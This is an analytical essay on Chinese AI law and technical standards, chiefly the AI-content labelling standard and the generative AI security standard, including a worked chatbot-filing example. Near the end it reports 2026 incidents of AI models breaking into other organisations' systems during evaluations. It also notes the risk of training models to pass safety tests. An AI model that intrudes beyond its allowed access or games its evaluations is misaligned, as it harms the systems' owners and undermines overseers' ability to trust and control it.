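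Lin Huanmin, in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("On the basic path of AI legislation", 2024), objects that AI risks are hard to assess and classify, and that a risk-based approach allows harm to occur. Lin wants the law to give people new rights and to let regulators experiment. Lin and Song disagree partly about who should act. Song's scheme mainly guides where agencies direct their efforts, which does little for a person harmed by a system graded low-risk. Under Lin's approach, that person would have a right to enforce.

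Song cites the AI regulations of Shanghai and Shenzhen as examples of lighter regulation, saying they encourage disclosure for medium- and low-risk AI products and services. Both are local regulations meant to promote the industry. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, Shanghai's regulation tolerates minor violations, while Shenzhen's makes it easier to test and try out AI systems deemed low-risk. Both cities also provide for expert bodies on AI ethics.

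The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more critical of such legislation, arguing that China's local AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. If Zhang is right, proportionality is a weak defence of these provisions. The necessity test favours disclosure over a stricter measure only when disclosure works equally well, and a city competing for AI companies has reason to assume it does.

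China has no general national AI statute to supply the framework that Song's scheme needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the plan for one to 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk AI. Song's general scheme suggests a similar arrangement, but his 2025 article does not say which agency should regulate AI or what role technical standards should play in regulating it.

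For now, the grading of algorithms rests on lower-ranking documents. Song cites the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, a departmental rule that calls for algorithms to be graded and classified and requires companies to file those that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Song recommends filing as one of the tools for low risks, but here the state uses it for the algorithms it considers most concerning. If a high grade is to bring heavier restrictions than filing, his argument would require the legislature to define that grade first.

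## China's AI standards examined through Song's argument

Technical standards already contain much of the detail of Chinese AI regulation. Song does not discuss the standards on generative AI in his 2025 article, so applying his argument to them requires inference.

### Committees, plans and targets

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set out the general plan for AI standards, including those that TC260 drafts. MIIT, the industry ministry, issued the plan with the national cyberspace, planning and standardization authorities. Its targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards. Safety and governance make up one of the plan's seven branches. The others cover areas including chips, large models, robots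 and smart farming. The plan's main purpose is to help the industry grow, and counting documents and companies does little to show whether the standards make AI safer.

China seems to have passed the international target easily. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) counts 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors. The total of 78 covers several years' work and may include unfinished standards. China and other countries have also proposed an international guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

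On 28 February 2025, SAMR and the standardization agency issued the mandatory labelling standard and a recommended standard on evaluating large models, GB/T 45288.2-2025. In April they issued recommended standards on the security of generative AI services, on training data and on data annotation.

The newest plan dates from 3 November 2026. Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, together with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods and supervised trials to ease the burden. In remarks carried by Caijing, Wang also promised faster standard-setting to make AI easier for industries to adopt. The agency thus expects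 standards to promote the adoption of AI as well as restrain it. The reports include no thresholds or date for the life-cycle standards.

### Three documents on generative AI

GB 45438-2025, or SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), is a mandatory national standard. A visible label on a picture or video must state that AI generated or synthesised the content, in characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 video. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. A sound file may carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI". Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving their name or code, a number for the item, and a value for confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Digital watermarks are optional.

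A 2022 departmental rule on deep synthesis, the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, requires a visible label on certain content that might confuse the public. The *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the details of that duty, according to an official announcement reposted by zgm.cn, and also require providers to comply with mandatory national standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the measures with a numbered notice, which suggests that they are an administrative normative document. If so, a mandatory standard has firmer legal force than the measures it supports. By Song's reasoning, a departmental rule is probably a sufficient basis here, because a label restricts a provider only lightly.

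GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), is a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its legal basis is the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a departmental rule that requires security assessment and filing for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to a note in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. TC260-003 has no GB number and ranks below a recommended standard. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* says that TC260-003 covers training data, algorithms and generated content, and requires providers to assess and reduce the risks.

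| | GB 45438-2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260-003 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal force | Mandatory | Recommended | Technical document of a committee |
| Legal hook | Standardization Law, 2022 deep synthesis rule, 2025 labelling measures | 2023 generative AI measures | 2023 generative AI measures |
| Typical requirement | Label height of at least 5%, shown for two seconds | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source; at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable | Assessment of data, models and output |
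| Who checks | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities; app stores | The provider or a third party, then officials at filing | The provider, then officials at filing |
| Cost of failure | Penalties under existing laws and rules | No penalty of its own, but trouble with filing | No penalty of its own, but trouble with filing |

All three are backed by general sanctions. DLA Piper lists fines, warnings, suspension of the service or the business licence, blocking and blacklisting, and the authorities have broad discretion to choose among them.

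### A chatbot provider prepares to file

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Because the chatbot can influence public opinion, the 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing. The measures do not specify how many bad answers are acceptable, so the company turns to the standard GB/T 45654-2025.

The provider starts with the training data. It samples 1,000 pages from a web forum and finds illegal or "unhealthy" information on 60 of them. That is 6%, above the 5% limit, so the provider may not collect data from the forum. It samples the remaining sources again after collection and filters all the data before training. An appendix of reference methods suggests that someone then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data and that at least 96% of them be acceptable.

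Next the company tests the model. The appendix recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. If the company samples 1,000 answers, no more than 100 may contain any of those risks. The appendix also recommends at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the company cannot pass by making the model refuse every political subject.

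Finally, the company gives officials its assessment and, under the labelling measures, materials on how it labels content. App stores must also check those materials. The standard still applies after launch. For example, it requires the company to let users stop their input from being used for training, in no more than four clicks if the control is a menu option.

Formally, the company could ignore the standard and show in some other way that its bot is safe, but in practice this would be risky. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 presents it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, and DLA Piper treats it as guidance on how to file. An official who has to judge a model will naturally ask for the figures in the standard. The voluntary text therefore becomes close to compulsory for a company that needs to file, through the de facto binding effect that Song describes for detailed grading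 criteria.

It is less certain how strictly officials apply each threshold. CSET doubts that the more demanding requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often. Filing can also be superficial. Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Standardization Paradigm in the EU’s AI Act and Its Enlightenment for China*, examined the public filings for algorithms that recommend news and information. They found that officials mostly checked the form of the filings, and that companies described their systems in jargon such as "Transformer architecture" and "tf-serving". Filing a chatbot involves a fuller assessment, but the company still produces most of the evidence.

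If officials can keep a chatbot off the market until it meets the standard, filing would work like a licence, and Chinese law does not let ministries create licences by departmental rule. Song's principle that heavier restrictions need a more precise statutory basis leads to the same objection. To resolve it, the legislature could put the requirement in a statute, or officials could let a company launch once it has filed complete information and inspect it later.

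### Drafters, strictness and complaints

GB/T 45654-2025 names 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and the rest are mostly universities and state institutes, one of them under the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no consumer association. The companies know which tests are feasible and what they cost, but they also have to pass them. Song's case for consulting the public as well as industry and experts applies with some force here, since the drafters decided what a chatbot may tell hundreds of millions of people.

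GB 45438-2025 gives less information about who wrote it. Its foreword names the central cyberspace office as the body that proposed and administers the standard, but lists no drafters. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that TC260 and SAMR finalised it. A company that finds the 5% rule unworkable can therefore identify the responsible agencies, but not who chose the figure.

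The labelling rules do reasonably well on the strictness part of Song's proportionality test. A label is much less restrictive than a ban, and a user who accepts responsibility for labelling can ask for content without a visible label, provided the company keeps a record for at least six months. The rules are weaker on suitability, because a fraudster can crop a picture or strip its metadata and is unlikely to obey the measures' ban on doing so.

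The 90% pass rate is harder to defend. It measures how often the bot gives bad answers but not how much harm each would do, and Song's definition of risk includes both. A rude remark about people from one province counts the same as encouragement to a suicidal user. Services in medicine, psychological counselling and finance must have protection suited to their risk, but the standard sets no higher pass rate for them than for a homework helper.

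Anyone who wants to challenge these figures will face the same obstacles that hinder judicial review of any standard. A company punished over a label can dispute the facts, for example by measuring the characters. The chatbot company is worse off if its filing stalls, because there may be no formal decision to contest and the correspondence may not mention GB/T 45654-2025. Citizens can use the complaint channels that providers are supposed to set up under the standard, but these deal with a provider's conduct and cannot change the standard.

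In a lawsuit for damages, the standard may help the provider. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that compliance with a recommended standard can count as favourable evidence. A judge who followed Chen Wei would accept such evidence only if the standard still measured safety properly, and that would be open to doubt for a counselling bot.

### Content and capabilities

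The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 mainly concern content. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services with higher safety requirements. In the introduction to its translation of the 2024 draft, CSET judged that the main aim was to stop AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It included defamation and copyright infringement in that category, along with criticism of the Party's rule.

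The list has no entry for helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer, or for a model that deceives its developers. The entries on terrorism and on other illegal content might cover some dangerous answers. The standard also requires providers to look for backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, which protects the model from attackers but does little to prevent harm caused by the model itself.

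TC260-003 had gone slightly further, with a request that providers be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The request had no test attached, and the requirements of GB/T 45654-2025 do not repeat it. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is guidance, and a chatbot provider does not have to pass any test based on it.

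TC260 has since moved closer to practical controls. Its draft ethical guidelines of April 2026 list the weakening of human control as one of five main risks, according to DLA Piper. In July 2026 it issued guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. They recommend giving an agent as little access as possible, keeping logs, and requiring confirmation before high-risk operations. These measures could limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but they are meant for organisations that deploy agents and give developers no criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to finish training or release.

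ifeng describes incidents in 2026 in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and, in three cases, Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during evaluations. GB/T 45654-2025 would have been poorly suited to preventing such incidents. It defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, but these models were still being tested, and its bank of questions about forbidden content does not show what a model will do with network access.

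By Song's reasoning, the problem here is the grading itself. The filing rules cover services based on their influence on public opinion, so a powerful model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them. Standards for the whole life cycle could close this gap if they covered training and internal testing and graded models by their capabilities. In remarks Sina published the same day, Wang Ruomeng also called for countries to develop safety governance standards together, citing the year's AI incidents as the reason.

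### For and against governing AI by standards

In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that China regulates AI well because it responds to concrete problems with quick, narrow rules and then builds on them, as it did with labelling. Her argument is about regulation in general, but it also fits standards, since the labelling measures would be much harder to follow without the 5% rule and the metadata format. An expert commentary in Huanqiu similarly praises the labelling standard for turning general requirements into something companies can carry out. Zhang has a stake in China's AI standards, as she and her university are both listed among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025.

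The dates only partly support the argument for speed. TC260-003 came out about six months after the 2023 measures took effect. The recommended national standard took another 14 months, and its text appeared on TC260's website two months after that. TC260-003, the fastest of these instruments, also had the least formal procedure behind it. Song and Zhao Jingyao examined this trade-off between speed and procedure in American policy statements.

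In *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) use "soft law" for norms that the state does not enforce, including many technical standards. They think AI needs these norms because legislation is slow, regulators lack expertise, and a soft rule can be tried out and corrected before it becomes law. But they describe standards bodies that settle a draft among industry contacts before inviting comments on a website. They add that small companies have little say and that dominant ones may promote standards that keep competitors out.

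They also warn that regulators may use soft law to impose hard regulation, bypassing the legislative process. The chatbot company's experience comes close to this. They recommend wider participation, clear limits on agencies' powers, and review of soft law for conflicts with legislation. Song would probably agree with these, but none would ensure that a standard tests for the right danger. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. Unless the company keeps separate questions for the final assessment, it may train the model to pass the test. This is a version of Song's worry that firms work on whatever earns points.

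A common answer is to connect standards more closely to law. *Construction of Artificial Intelligence Standards and Law Synergistic Governance System* proposes that legislation remain the main instrument, with standards in support. Zhang and Ji prefer recommended standards that a law can make compulsory for particular uses. They are wary of mandatory standards for each field of application, because a general-purpose model works in many fields and its provider could therefore face overlapping requirements.

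Zhang and Ji take the European Union's AI Act as their example. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A provider may choose another method but must then show that it works. Wang and colleagues think Chinese standards function similarly, and in practice there is a resemblance. Wang Yiqun (2026) reports in *我国扎实推进人工智能国际标准化工作* that, according to SAMR, the EU has adopted a China-led standard on data quality as an important basis for assessing compliance.

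Yet the AI Act itself states what follows from meeting the standard, so an authority that disagrees with a provider has to rebut the presumption. The 2023 Chinese measures give the chatbot company no such protection. A company whose bot gives acceptable answers 95% of the time cannot insist that officials accept its filing, but one whose bot scores 85% should expect them to object. Zhang and Ji want a future Chinese AI law to include provisions that formally make room for standards. If the law also stated what a company gains by complying, officials would find it harder to treat the standard as binding on companies but not on themselves.
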